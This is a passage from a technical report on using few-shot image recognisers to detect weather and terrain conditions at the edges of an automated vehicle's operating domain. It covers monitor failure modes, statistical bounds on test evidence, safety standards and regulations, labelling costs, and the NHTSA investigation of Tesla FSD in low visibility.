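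Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already removed images outside the ODD. This is plausible for the rare hazardous misses, but the detector still missed an object in about four in ten of the remaining images. They also took the weather and type of scene from the dataset's labels. In a car, a recogniser would have to supply these labels, and its mistakes would affect the rules.

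### Checking a few-shot monitor

A few-shot recogniser used as an ODD monitor is a learned component, so it can fail in the conditions it is supposed to report. An out-of-distribution check could use the distance to the nearest prototype, which would have exposed the dust storm that the softmax labelled clear. But the engineer has to set a limit on what distance counts as normal. Dario and colleagues had thousands of training images from which to estimate normal image properties. With five images per condition, a strict limit would reject many ordinary scenes, and a loose one could let dust through. Setting the limit from the encoder's pre-training data is not a simple alternative, because that data may include dust storms, which the recogniser has no label for.

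A monitor also adds less protection if it fails on the same images as the main perception model. Suppose in fog the main model misses a car in 5% of images, and the recogniser misses the fog in 10%. If these errors are independent, both occur in 0.5% of images. If the recogniser misses the fog in half the images where the main model misses the car, both occur in 2.5%. The recogniser's overall miss rate can be 10% in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

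The two models are likely to fail together when they use the same camera, since a dirty lens or low sun affects both. Sharing an encoder saves computing time but also makes shared errors likely. A check based on another source, such as lidar, a rain sensor or a weather report, is less likely to fail at the same moment. Engineers can measure how often the models fail together by running both on the same labelled images.

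### Declining to answer

When its confidence is low, the recogniser can abstain from answering. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) bases this decision on whether an image looks typical of the class that CLIP has chosen. The method reduces each embedding to 128 numbers and fits a Gaussian distribution to the labelled images of each class. Its confidence score is the average of the image's typicality under the chosen class's distribution and CLIP's ordinary confidence. An image that matches the word "fog" but looks unlike the labelled fog images gets a lower score.

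The table shows how many errors remained when the threshold kept 95% of the correct answers:

| Test images | Using ordinary confidence | Using the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 65.3% | 54.1% |
| Satellite images | 81.2% | 3.4% |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 77.7% | 78.4% |

The combined score worked very well on satellite images, but more than half of the errors remained on ordinary photographs. On the difficult photographs, where the Gaussians came from ordinary ImageNet images, the score did slightly worse than confidence alone. Abstention therefore gave little protection under this shift.

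These results use full training sets. Lin and colleagues also report good results on ImageNet with ten images per class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so that is 10,000 images. An engineer with ten images of each of five conditions has only 50. Fifty images can define at most 49 independent directions of variation, which is too few for a reduction to 128 numbers. The method would need a smaller embedding, and its accuracy with one is uncertain.

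When the recogniser abstains in a moving car, the car must still respond, for example by slowing down, relying on another sensor or starting a fallback. At ten frames per second, a threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers causes an unnecessary abstention every two seconds on average, so the car cannot start a fallback each time.

### Combining frames over time

Temporal smoothing bases each decision on several frames. Suppose a fog recogniser finds fog in 90% of foggy frames and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear ones. If it processes ten frames per second and its errors are independent, requiring two or three reports within each block of five frames has these effects:

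| Rule for reporting fog | Fog missed | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 10% of frames | 5 seconds |
| Two of five frames | 0.05% of blocks | 2.2 minutes |
| Three of five frames | 0.9% of blocks | 1.8 hours |

Real errors are not independent from one frame to the next. A droplet on the lens can affect every frame for minutes, and smoothing then only repeats the mistake. Smoothing works best on brief disturbances, such as spray from a passing lorry.

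Smoothing also delays the response. Waiting for three foggy frames takes about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels eight metres. A majority vote over 30 seconds would take at least 15 seconds to change, during which the car would travel about 420 metres. That delay may be acceptable when fog thickens slowly, but it is too long at a tunnel entrance.

Salvi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for detected objects. Their tracker keeps a car on record until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a brief gap does no harm. After that, another five missed frames lead to a collision with a stopped car. Keeping cars on record for longer would cover longer gaps, but the tracker would also keep reporting cars that had already left.

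An engineer can make the system quick to report fog and slow to clear the report. For example, it might stop automated driving when it classifies two frames in five as foggy, and allow it again only after a minute without a report. Under the assumptions in the table, this rule would miss very little fog, but false alarms would make automated driving unavailable for about a third of the time in clear weather. Requiring three frames would reduce this downtime to about 1%, but the system would miss more fog.

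## How much testing does a safety claim need?

Few-shot learning reduces the labelling needed for training but not for testing. Five images of fog may be enough to build a fog recogniser, because the encoder has already learned from millions of other images. Showing that the recogniser works takes far more than five, because each test image gives only one result, right or wrong, and the number of results limits what the manufacturer can claim.

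### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a recogniser has a true recall of r, and an engineer tests it on n independent images of fog. The probability that it recognises all of them is rⁿ. After a perfect result, the engineer can rule out any recall so low that this result would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting rⁿ to 0.05 gives the 95% lower bound on recall:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten images, the bound is 74%. A recogniser that misses 26% of all fog would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty. With ten images per concept, as in ODD-TAX-232, even a perfect score supports no stronger claim than that. Higher claims require many more images:

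| Claimed recall | Images required if the recogniser misses none | Images required if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The engineer has to decide before the test whether to allow a miss. If the engineer restarted with new images after every miss until one run was perfect, a poor recogniser would get many chances to pass.

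A recogniser also has to be considerably better than claimed to pass reliably. If its true recall is exactly 99%, it has only a 5% chance of recognising all 299 images. At 99.5% the chance is 22%, and at 99.9% it is 74%.

Claiming 99% recall for each of the 24 conditions in ContextVLM requires 24 × 299, or 7,176, positive images. The number of different photographs may be smaller, because an image of a motorway in fog at dusk can count towards several conditions. The 95% confidence applies to each condition separately. For 95% confidence in all 24 claims together, a simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 24, which raises the requirement to 615 images per condition, or 14,760 in total.

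These figures do not cover combinations of conditions. Testing each of the 276 pairs on 299 images would take 82,524 images, although some pairs, such as day and night, cannot occur.

Rare conditions are also hard to find. If one image in 200 shows fog, an engineer has to search about 59,800 random images to find 299 foggy ones. Using another model to pick out likely fog images saves time, but it may select mostly fog that is easy to recognise automatically.

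A test result applies only to the recogniser tested. A new support set produces a new recogniser, and since accuracy can vary widely between support sets, the engineer has to test again. Abrecht and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation on the same test images leaks information about them to developers, even when the developers never see the images.

### Frames, drives and encounters

The bound assumes that the results are independent, but results on frames from the same drive are not. Abrecht and colleagues point out that even frames from different drives may be related if they come from the same part of a city. The Cityscapes dataset assigns each city to only one of its subsets, so such recordings are not split between training and test data.

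Test frames can depend on one another even when they are kept separate from the training data. Suppose an engineer tests a recogniser on 299 foggy frames from ten drives, and it recognises them all. If it tends to get all the frames in a drive right or all of them wrong, the test contains only ten independent results. The 95% confidence lower bound on its recognition rate is then 74%, rather than the 99% that 299 independent frames would give.

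A rate per image is also a poor guide to performance on the road, where a car has to report each stretch of fog once. Suppose a recogniser misses 5% of foggy images. If the misses are scattered evenly, it will report almost every stretch of fog within a fraction of a second, but if they are concentrated in a few stretches, it may miss one stretch in twenty completely. The engineer should therefore count each stretch of fog as one trial.

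### Matching the test to the conditions of use

A test set can misrepresent how people will use the car even if its images are independent. Reliability engineers describe the intended use with an operational profile, which gives the expected frequency of each kind of input. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a profile to estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify a random input from its intended use.

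For example, suppose a recogniser misclassifies 1% of images by day and 10% by night. Its overall error rate then depends on when the cars drive:

| Use | Share of images at night | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set with equal numbers | 50% | 5.5% |
| Commuter cars | 10% | 1.9% |
| Night delivery vans | 90% | 9.1% |

Although the recogniser is the same in every row, a manufacturer that tests it for commuters can't use the result for delivery vans. Dong and colleagues also include evidence on how often small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer, because a classifier that is right on a test image may be wrong on one that looks almost the same.

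They distinguish this kind of testing from debug testing, in which engineers search for as many failures as they can. Debug testing helps improve a recogniser, but engineers choose images that are likely to cause errors, so the error rate on those images does not estimate the error rate in use. Fixing every error they find does not show that few remain.

An operational profile also helps to decide what recall to claim. Dong and colleagues start from a safety target for the whole system and divide it among the components. One of their tools is fault-tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine to cause an accident. In an invented example, a manufacturer allows one dangerous event from missed fog per million hours of driving. Its cars enter fog once every 100 hours, and one missed entry in 100 leads to danger. If m is the share of fog entries that the recogniser may miss, then

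(1/100) × m × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000

The permitted miss rate m is 1%, so the recogniser must report at least 99% of fog entries. Testing this takes at least 299 fog entries without a miss, or about 29,900 hours of ordinary driving. If one missed entry in ten led to danger, the permitted miss rate would fall to 0.1%, and the test would take about 299,500 hours. Test drivers can save time by going where fog is forecast, provided that the fog they find is representative of the fog customers will encounter.

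### Measures that matter for safety

An overall error rate can hide a dangerous weakness, as it did with the dust images in the calibration example, so an engineer has to report recall for each condition. Abrecht and colleagues, writing about tasks such as object detection, add that average error rates weight all errors equally, although some matter more for safety than others.

Recall per encounter also needs a time limit. If the car must respond to fog within three seconds, a report after ten seconds counts as a miss. The zero-failure bound then applies to the share of encounters that the recogniser reports in time.

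For false alarms, the useful figure is the number per hour of driving in which the condition is absent. At ten frames per second, a recogniser that raises false alarms on 0.1% of clear frames does so on 36 frames per hour. These could be 36 separate interruptions or a single one lasting 3.6 seconds. If separate false alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is exp(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the rate:

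λ = 3.0/T

The engineer therefore needs 300 hours of clear driving without a false alarm to claim at most one per 100 hours. These hours are often easier to collect than hours of driving in fog, since most driving is in clear conditions.

Results for each site show whether a recogniser works only in familiar places. The zero-failure bound applies to sites as well as images. If a recogniser meets its target at all ten randomly chosen sites, the engineer can claim only that it would do so at 74% or more of similar sites. To claim 95% or more, the engineer needs it to meet the target at all 59 of 59 such sites, however many images come from each one.

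### How much each error matters

Two missed conditions can have very different consequences. Missing fog on an empty road at low speed may do no harm, while missing it in fast, dense traffic may cause a crash. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, measured such differences for a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid others. They used a simulation of the aircraft and its controller to estimate ρ(s, ε), the future cost of making perception error ε in situation s. This cost can be an average over possible outcomes or, for a more cautious estimate, an average over only the worst ones. The importance of correct perception in a situation is then

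w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

where ρ(s, 0) is the cost with no error. When a collision is already unavoidable, w(s) is low because seeing the other aircraft no longer helps. It is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. For a car approaching fog, the most important images would probably be those from the last moments in which it can still slow down safely, rather than those from deep inside the fog.

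Corso and colleagues used these values in two ways. They generated more training images of situations with a high w(s), and they added the estimated risk to the training loss. They tested the changes in 1,000 simulated encounters in which the aircraft would come dangerously close if neither took action. Using both changes led to 37% fewer near-collisions than ordinary training. Changing the training images alone gave a 33% reduction, while changing the loss alone helped only slightly.

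Another experiment tested the method with very little data, on a system that keeps a pendulum upright using camera images. With 50 training examples spread evenly over all situations, the pendulum stayed up for 152 time steps on average. With 50 examples chosen by risk, it stayed up for the full 500 steps in all five trials. Choosing examples by their effect on the system may therefore help when labels are scarce, though a pendulum is much simpler than a car in traffic.

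To use this method for fog, engineers would need a simulation of how the car responds to late or missing reports. They would also have to include the danger of false alarms, since a car that stops unnecessarily in traffic can cause a collision. Corso and colleagues ignored this danger because false alarms in their system reduce efficiency without making a collision more likely. They point out that their method gives no safety guarantee, so a system trained this way still needs separate testing.

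### Standards for safety and machine learning

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but performs inadequately, such as when a car fails to recognise a stop sign. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use, both to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks. Failing to recognise a fog bank fits the standard's scope well, but Rabe argues in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that the standard lacks explicit support for managing datasets.

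Rabe proposes writing the ODD as a set of scenarios and linking every recorded image to the scenarios it shows. Engineers could then check whether the data cover every scenario, whether each scenario has enough images and whether the overall mix represents the ODD fairly. For test data, the zero-failure bound could determine how many images each scenario needs. The proposal is part of a doctoral project, which still plans to try the process on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes.

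Rabe's criticism does not take account of ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which also covers training and test data. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, explains how to build the part of a safety case for a machine-learning component. It covers safety requirements, data, training and testing, and keeps the final test data away from the developers.

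Separate guidance from York is more specific about recognising the operating environment. Hawkins says that a manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely in the conditions defined by its operational design domain (ODD), detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Engineers can also use the ODD definition as a checklist for the coverage of their training and test data. If the manufacturer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, Hawkins suggests restricting the ODD further. But a car whose ODD excludes fog still has to detect fog in order to stop driving.

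### UN and EU rules

The UN rules on automated driving were not yet in force in late 2026. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect about a month after the June vote, but under the official notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

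According to UN News, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. But they have considerable freedom in how they do so. The rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer that claims 99% recall for fog would therefore have to justify both the figure and the test that produced it.

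Work on how to interpret the rules has continued. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a draft diagram in which a system on standby may already be checking whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a draft passage that would let a manufacturer expand into a new area without changing the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or driving behaviour differ in the new area, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case. Because a recogniser can lose accuracy in a new place, considering the conditions there ought to include retesting it.

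Some questions about ODD exits remained open in October 2026. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs discusses whether a system should deactivate after leaving its ODD and how it should record what happens next. Another British paper identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessment.

The EU already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. Its definition of operational safety mentions missed and false detections, and disturbances such as fog and rain. Manufacturers must describe how the system stays safe when conditions exceed the ODD, and document their acceptance criteria, test scenarios and methods.

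An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds more specific rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The system must check the conditions for activation and deactivation against the ODD, and the authority that approves the vehicle sets the pass/fail criteria. If a car only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside.

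### Few-shot learning under these rules

None of the requirements described above mentions few-shot learning, either to permit or to prohibit it. They concern the risk and the evidence for safety rather than the number of training images. A manufacturer could in principle train a recogniser on five images per condition, but would still have to show that it works throughout the ODD and at the ODD's limits.

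The timing of the learning may matter more. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the UN rules, lists a prohibition on self-modifying systems. Depending on its exact scope, this prohibition could affect a car that adds new support images while in use. It seems less likely to apply to a recogniser that engineers adapt, test and then install without further learning.

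Even then, adding a condition changes a system that an authority has already approved. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers manage such changes through an organisational system covering data, model development, testing and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal aims to avoid product-specific tests for AI and a new approval for every model update. If regulators adopted it, the manufacturer's own procedures would probably largely determine how much testing a new dust recogniser needs.

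## When is the saving on data worth the added errors?

To add a condition to a recogniser, engineers have to collect images, label them, test the recogniser, and maintain it as cameras and roads change. Few-shot learning mainly reduces the collection and labelling needed for training. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how expensive those two steps are and how serious the consequences of the extra errors are in use.

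### What labels cost

Labelling time is best documented for pixel-level labels, which assign each part of an image to a class such as road, car or sky. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports an average of more than 1.5 hours per image. Bad weather makes the work slower. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report an average of 3.3 hours for each of 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow, or about 13,200 hours in total. Their annotators first labelled what they could identify with certainty, then used the original video and a picture of the same place in clear weather to fill in the rest. A later driving dataset, *MUSES* (2024), took 11,827 hours to label 2,500 images, or 4.7 hours each.

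Annotators can work much faster if they accept rougher labels. Cityscapes annotators also labelled images coarsely, in under seven minutes each, and 97% of the pixels they labelled got the same class as in the careful version. They gave up accuracy at the edges of objects, so the 97% probably covers the easier parts of each image. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled each stretch of street once in 3D instead of frame by frame. A batch of about 240 frames took three hours, or about 45 seconds per frame.

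Few-shot learning saves far more labelling time for a terrain recogniser that has to outline the ground, and so needs pixel-level labels, than for a weather recogniser, which needs only tags for the whole image, such as "fog" or "no fog". *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) assumes that a tag takes one second. At that speed, the 35,208 answers that Sural and colleagues gave by hand would take about ten hours, and the 1.6 million answers for their larger set about 444 hours. If each answer took five seconds, the larger set would need about 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

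### What waiting for weather costs

Collecting images of different weather can take longer than labelling them. For *Weather and Light Level Classification for Autonomous Driving*, Dhananjaya, Ravi Kumar and Yogamani (2021) recorded video in Germany for two years to capture different weather. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded for only several days in Switzerland, but they drove every route a second time in clear weather, kept only the parts where the bad weather was intense, and allowed just one difficult condition per recording. All their foggy images were taken in daytime, so an engineer who needs fog at night has to collect it separately.

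An example with invented prices shows how the costs compare. Suppose a test car and its driver cost 60 euros per hour, and they need ten hours to find a stretch of fog, even with a weather forecast. Each stretch then costs 600 euros to record. Labelling an image costs 1 euro, and the manufacturer wants to claim 99% recall, which requires 299 test stretches without a miss:

| Cost of adding fog (invented prices) | Few-shot: 16 images from 16 stretches | Ordinary training: 1,000 images from 100 stretches |
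|---|---|---|
| Collection for training | €9,600 | €60,000 |
| Labelling for training | €16 | €1,000 |
| Testing on 299 stretches | €179,699 | €179,699 |
| Total | €189,315 | €240,699 |

Few-shot learning reduces the training cost by 84% but the total cost by only 21%, because testing costs the same either way. If it were enough to claim 90% recall, testing would need only 29 stretches, and few-shot learning would reduce the total cost by 66%. Few-shot learning therefore saves the largest share of the total cost in uses that need only a modest safety claim.

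Maintenance costs depend on what changes. If engineers replace a few support images, they can test the new recogniser on the existing recordings, although repeated use makes those recordings a less reliable test. If the manufacturer changes the camera, the old recordings may no longer represent what the new camera records, and the manufacturer may have to pay most of the total cost again.

### Comparing the cost of labels with the cost of errors

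The total cost of a recogniser over some period of use is roughly

C = c·n + M(1 − r)·L + F·K

Here n is the number of labelled images and c the cost of each. M is the number of times the vehicles encounter one of the conditions, r the recall and L the average loss from a miss. F is the number of false alarms and K the average loss from each. More labels are worth buying if they reduce the last two terms by more than they add to the first.

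Suppose an engineer has 16 images for each of 24 conditions and is considering increasing that to 64 per condition. The images are already in an archive, and finding, labelling and checking each one costs 5 euros, so the extra 1,152 images cost 5,760 euros. If they raise recall from 0.90 to 0.93, the recogniser misses 70 of 1,000 encounters instead of 100. The extra images are worth their cost if avoiding a miss is worth more than 5,760/30, or 192 euros. These figures and the variations below are invented.

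If the new recogniser also raised 20 more false alarms, each costing 50 euros, the labels would have to save another 1,000 euros to be worth their cost. This would raise the break-even loss per miss to about 225 euros.

The number of encounters matters more. The manufacturer pays for the labels once, but every vehicle repeats the errors. With the labels, a fleet with 100,000 encounters would avoid 3,000 misses, so they would be worth buying if a miss cost more than 1.92 euros. A single forestry robot with 50 encounters would avoid only one or two misses, so a miss would have to cost more than 3,840 euros. Saving on labels therefore makes more sense for a few specialised machines than for a mass-produced car.

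The engineer does not know the recall gain in advance and may find it hard to measure afterwards. If each version were tested on its own set of 299 encounters, the difference in recall would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, almost as large as the three-point gain. Testing both versions on the same encounters would usually reduce the standard error. Results from other projects give only a rough guide. ContextVLM, for example, achieved most of its improvement with the first 64 examples, but it measured F1 and accuracy on its own images.

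Distribution shift can cancel the gain from extra images. If they all come from one test track, recall on other roads may stay at 0.90, in which case the 5,760 euros spent on them would avoid no misses. Images from other sites might cost 20 euros each because of the travel, so the same money would buy 288 of them, or 12 per condition. If they raised recall on other roads to 0.92, they would avoid 20 misses and break even at 288 euros per miss, which is higher than in the original calculation.

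The formula can only rank recognisers that are safe enough to use. In the earlier fault-tree example, the car had to report at least 99% of fog entries, so a recogniser that reports 90% or 93% would be unacceptable at any price. An average loss per miss also gives little information about rare disasters. If one miss in 10,000 causes a loss of 5 million euros, the average is 500 euros per miss, but 1,000 encounters will usually include no such miss, so the cheaper recogniser will look like the right choice.

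### Uses with different consequences

The same recogniser can be good enough for one use and dangerous in another. The table applies the break-even of 192 euros to four uses, with invented losses:

| Use | Average loss per miss | Value of avoiding 30 misses | Worth €5,760 in labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recorded data | €1 | €30 | No |
| Auditing a route before driving | €50 | €1,500 | No |
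| Advising sensor fusion | €300 | €9,000 | Yes |
| Permitting or ending automated driving | €5,000 | €150,000 | Yes |

Searching recorded data is the most forgiving. Rigoll, Adolph and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPping the Limits*, used CLIP to find images of a given condition among the 8,012 pictures in ACDC, half of which show clear daytime scenes. The user types a word such as "fog", and the program sorts the images by how well they match. It then has to decide where the matches end. A fixed limit doesn't work because the range of scores differs from word to word, so Rigoll and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores, one for matches and one for the rest, and put the limit where the curves cross. This needs no labelled images:

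| Search word | Images returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 902 | 96% | 87% |
| Fog | 1,384 | 71% | 98% |
| Rain | 442 | 82% | 36% |
| Night | 983 | 85% | 83% |

Rigoll and colleagues consider both kinds of error acceptable here. Wrongly included images make a test set larger than necessary, and missed images make it smaller. The rain search still found 363 rainy images without manual work. With the best possible limit, it would have reached a recall of 81% and a precision of 66%, but finding that limit requires labels. A few labelled rain images might be enough to choose a better limit, which would be a low-risk use of few-shot learning.

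Missed images matter more if the search supplies the images for the final safety test. The 637 rainy images that the search missed are probably those in which rain is hardest to see. A recogniser tested only on the 363 it found would seem better than it is.

A route audit also leaves time for people to correct mistakes, so Ünal and colleagues accept a recall of 0.73 for it, as they do for compliance reports and for supplying scenes to a simulator. However, a person who reviews only the model's reports can remove false alarms but won't notice what the model missed. An audit can't predict whether there will be fog on a given day, and it works best for things that stay in place, such as missing lane markings, because the car can photograph them several times.

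When sensor fusion uses the recogniser's output, recognition errors directly affect driving, but other sensors can limit the harm. Dhananjaya and colleagues suggest using weather recognition to lower the system's confidence in its cameras. If the recogniser misses fog, the car relies on the cameras as much as it would have without a recogniser. A false alarm makes the car rely less on cameras that are working well, which could be dangerous when it needs information that only cameras can provide, such as the colour of a traffic light.

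The few-shot results so far are least convincing for deciding when to permit or end automated driving, where both misses and false alarms can be dangerous. This use also requires the most testing.

### A missed condition under investigation

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). It is examining whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver in time. The investigation does not concern few-shot learning.

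NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes. One of them killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The evaluation covered 2.4 million vehicles (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes.

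In the passages that Jalopnik quotes, NHTSA describes crashes in which Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses. In these, FSD again missed the impairment or warned too late for the driver to react, and it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A late warning therefore had much the same effect as a missed condition. Tesla later updated the detection system, but an analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

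The case also shows that a manufacturer needs labelled data after a system goes on sale. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving the system. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a manufacturer cannot find the conditions its system missed, it cannot estimate the resulting harm or collect the examples needed to correct the errors.

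On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which describes the failure as "potential". Electrek (2026) reports that the request has 24 parts and covers an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla has removed radar from its cars. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and as of July it had done neither.

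In a fleet of this size, the cost of labels is negligible compared with the cost of errors. Suppose each of the 3.2 million cars drove through one stretch of poor visibility a month with the system on. A three-point gain in recall would avoid about 1.15 million misses a year, and the 5,760 euros of labels in the earlier example would come to half a cent per miss avoided.

### Active learning

Active learning can also reduce the number of labels. Dhananjaya and colleagues started with 60,000 unlabelled images from 15,000 video clips. They labelled 500, chosen at random within groups, and used them to train a weather and light classifier. A small added network learned to predict the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, on each image. They picked the 200 images with the highest predicted loss, corrected their labels by hand and trained again.

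One cycle of active learning improved accuracy considerably. After several, a classifier trained on selected images roughly matched one trained on all of them. Selection eventually reduced the 60,000 images to about 1,100. But active learning did not shorten the two years of recording, because it can only choose from images already collected. A purely random starting set is also unsuitable for a rare condition. If one image in 200 shows fog, 500 random images will include only two or three foggy ones.

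The resulting classifier still made many errors, with F1 scores of 0.73 for fog, 0.75 for rain and 0.78 for snow. If precision and recall were equal, it would have missed more than a quarter of the foggy images. The same kind of classifier had an F1 of 0.87 on a public collection of weather photographs, so the driving images were harder, perhaps partly because the selection method favours difficult images. Active learning seems a good way to use a labelling budget, but these scores are too low for a recogniser used to decide when automated driving is allowed.

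### Learning from driven tracks

For terrain, the vehicle's own wheel tracks can serve as labels, as they did for V-STRONG. Seo, Sim and Shim (2023), in *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only*, used the same idea on about 20,000 images from paved and unpaved roads, snow, rain and night. Their program also uses lidar to exclude parts of the track that an obstacle hides from the camera. They compared the result with a network trained on hand-made labels from three datasets:

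| Test images | Training labels | Impassable ground marked passable | Passable ground marked impassable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own recordings | By hand | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Their own recordings | From driven tracks | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| RELLIS-3D | By hand | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| RELLIS-3D | From driven tracks | 14.7% | 14.9% |

On Seo and colleagues' own recordings, the automatic labels were about as good as the hand-made ones. However, the comparison favours the automatic method, because it learned from recordings of snow, rain and night, while the hand-made labels from the same collection covered only paved and unpaved roads. On RELLIS-3D, the automatic method made more than twice as many errors of each kind as the network trained on that dataset's hand-made labels. Seo and colleagues point out that some of those labels are wrong for this purpose, for example where thin overhanging plants cause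 an obstacle to be marked as passable. They needed 1,500 hand-labelled images to test the method on their own recordings.

In *Contrastive Label Disambiguation for Self-Supervised Terrain Traversability Learning in Off-Road Environments*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a lidar system on just 50 frames from one drive. It classified 89.5% of the ground correctly on another drive, compared with 82.4% for a method based on fixed rules. Its training used no hand-made labels, but people had to interpret the four kinds of terrain it found and decide which were passable. In the Gobi Desert, it classified some gullies as passable because their shape resembled that of safe ground, so a vehicle relying on it there could drive into one.

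Driven tracks cannot provide weather labels in this way, because a track across a foggy road does not show that there was fog. Data from another sensor sometimes can, as when Introvigne and colleagues used lidar to label heavy rain.

### Synthetic images

Synthetic images come with perfect labels because the rendering program keeps a record of what it draws. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) therefore counts their labelling time as zero, compared with about 75 minutes for a carefully labelled real image from BDD100K. This leaves out the work of building the virtual scenes. Synthetic images would be most useful for conditions that are hard to find, such as a sandstorm at night.

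The errors come from differences between rendered and real weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested adaptation methods whose developers had evaluated them only on the step from synthetic to real images. They applied these methods to a network trained on clear-weather street scenes, using unlabelled pictures of fog, night, rain and snow. Before adaptation, the network scored 38.0 out of 100 for how well its outlines matched the true ones. Four of the methods lowered the score to between 32.7 and 37.7, while the most successful of those listed here raised it:

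| Method | Score on bad-weather images |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.0 |
| ADVENT | 32.7 |
| CRST | 32.8 |
| AdaptSegNet | 33.4 |
| BDL | 37.7 |
| CLAN | 39.0 |
| FDA | 45.7 |

Success on synthetic images was therefore a poor guide to performance in real bad weather. These networks outline objects, so the result may not carry over to recognising the weather itself. An engineer who adds synthetic fog images to a support set can use a few real ones to check whether the encoder places real and synthetic fog close together, but the final test still needs images of real fog.

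### Machine labels with human checks

A model can also label the images, leaving people to check the doubtful ones. Dhananjaya and colleagues divided their images by predicted loss. The model labelled those with low loss, people labelled a small part with very high loss, and the rest were left for a better model. For snow, the model was more accurate on the 250 images with the lowest predicted loss than on the 250 with the highest, so the prediction helped separate safe labels from doubtful ones.

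Searching for rare conditions with CLIP can save a lot of viewing time. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images show fog, and CLIP makes errors at the same rates as in the fog search on ACDC. It would return about 49 foggy images and 568 others. A person would then look through about 620 images instead of 10,000, though only 8% of them would show fog. The real saving may be smaller, because the fog in ACDC is intense and easier to recognise than mist.

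Careful checking also takes time. In *MUSES*, quality control took 44% to 50% of the annotation time, depending on how difficult the image was. If people checked machine-made pixel labels just as thoroughly, automatic labeling could save only about half of the annotation time. Tags for the whole image are much quicker to check.

The checks also have to include images that the model rejected. In the rain search on ACDC, a person who looked through the 442 results would remove 79 wrong ones but would find none of the 637 rainy images that the search missed. A random sample of 200 rejected images would contain about 17 rainy ones, enough to show that the search had missed many.
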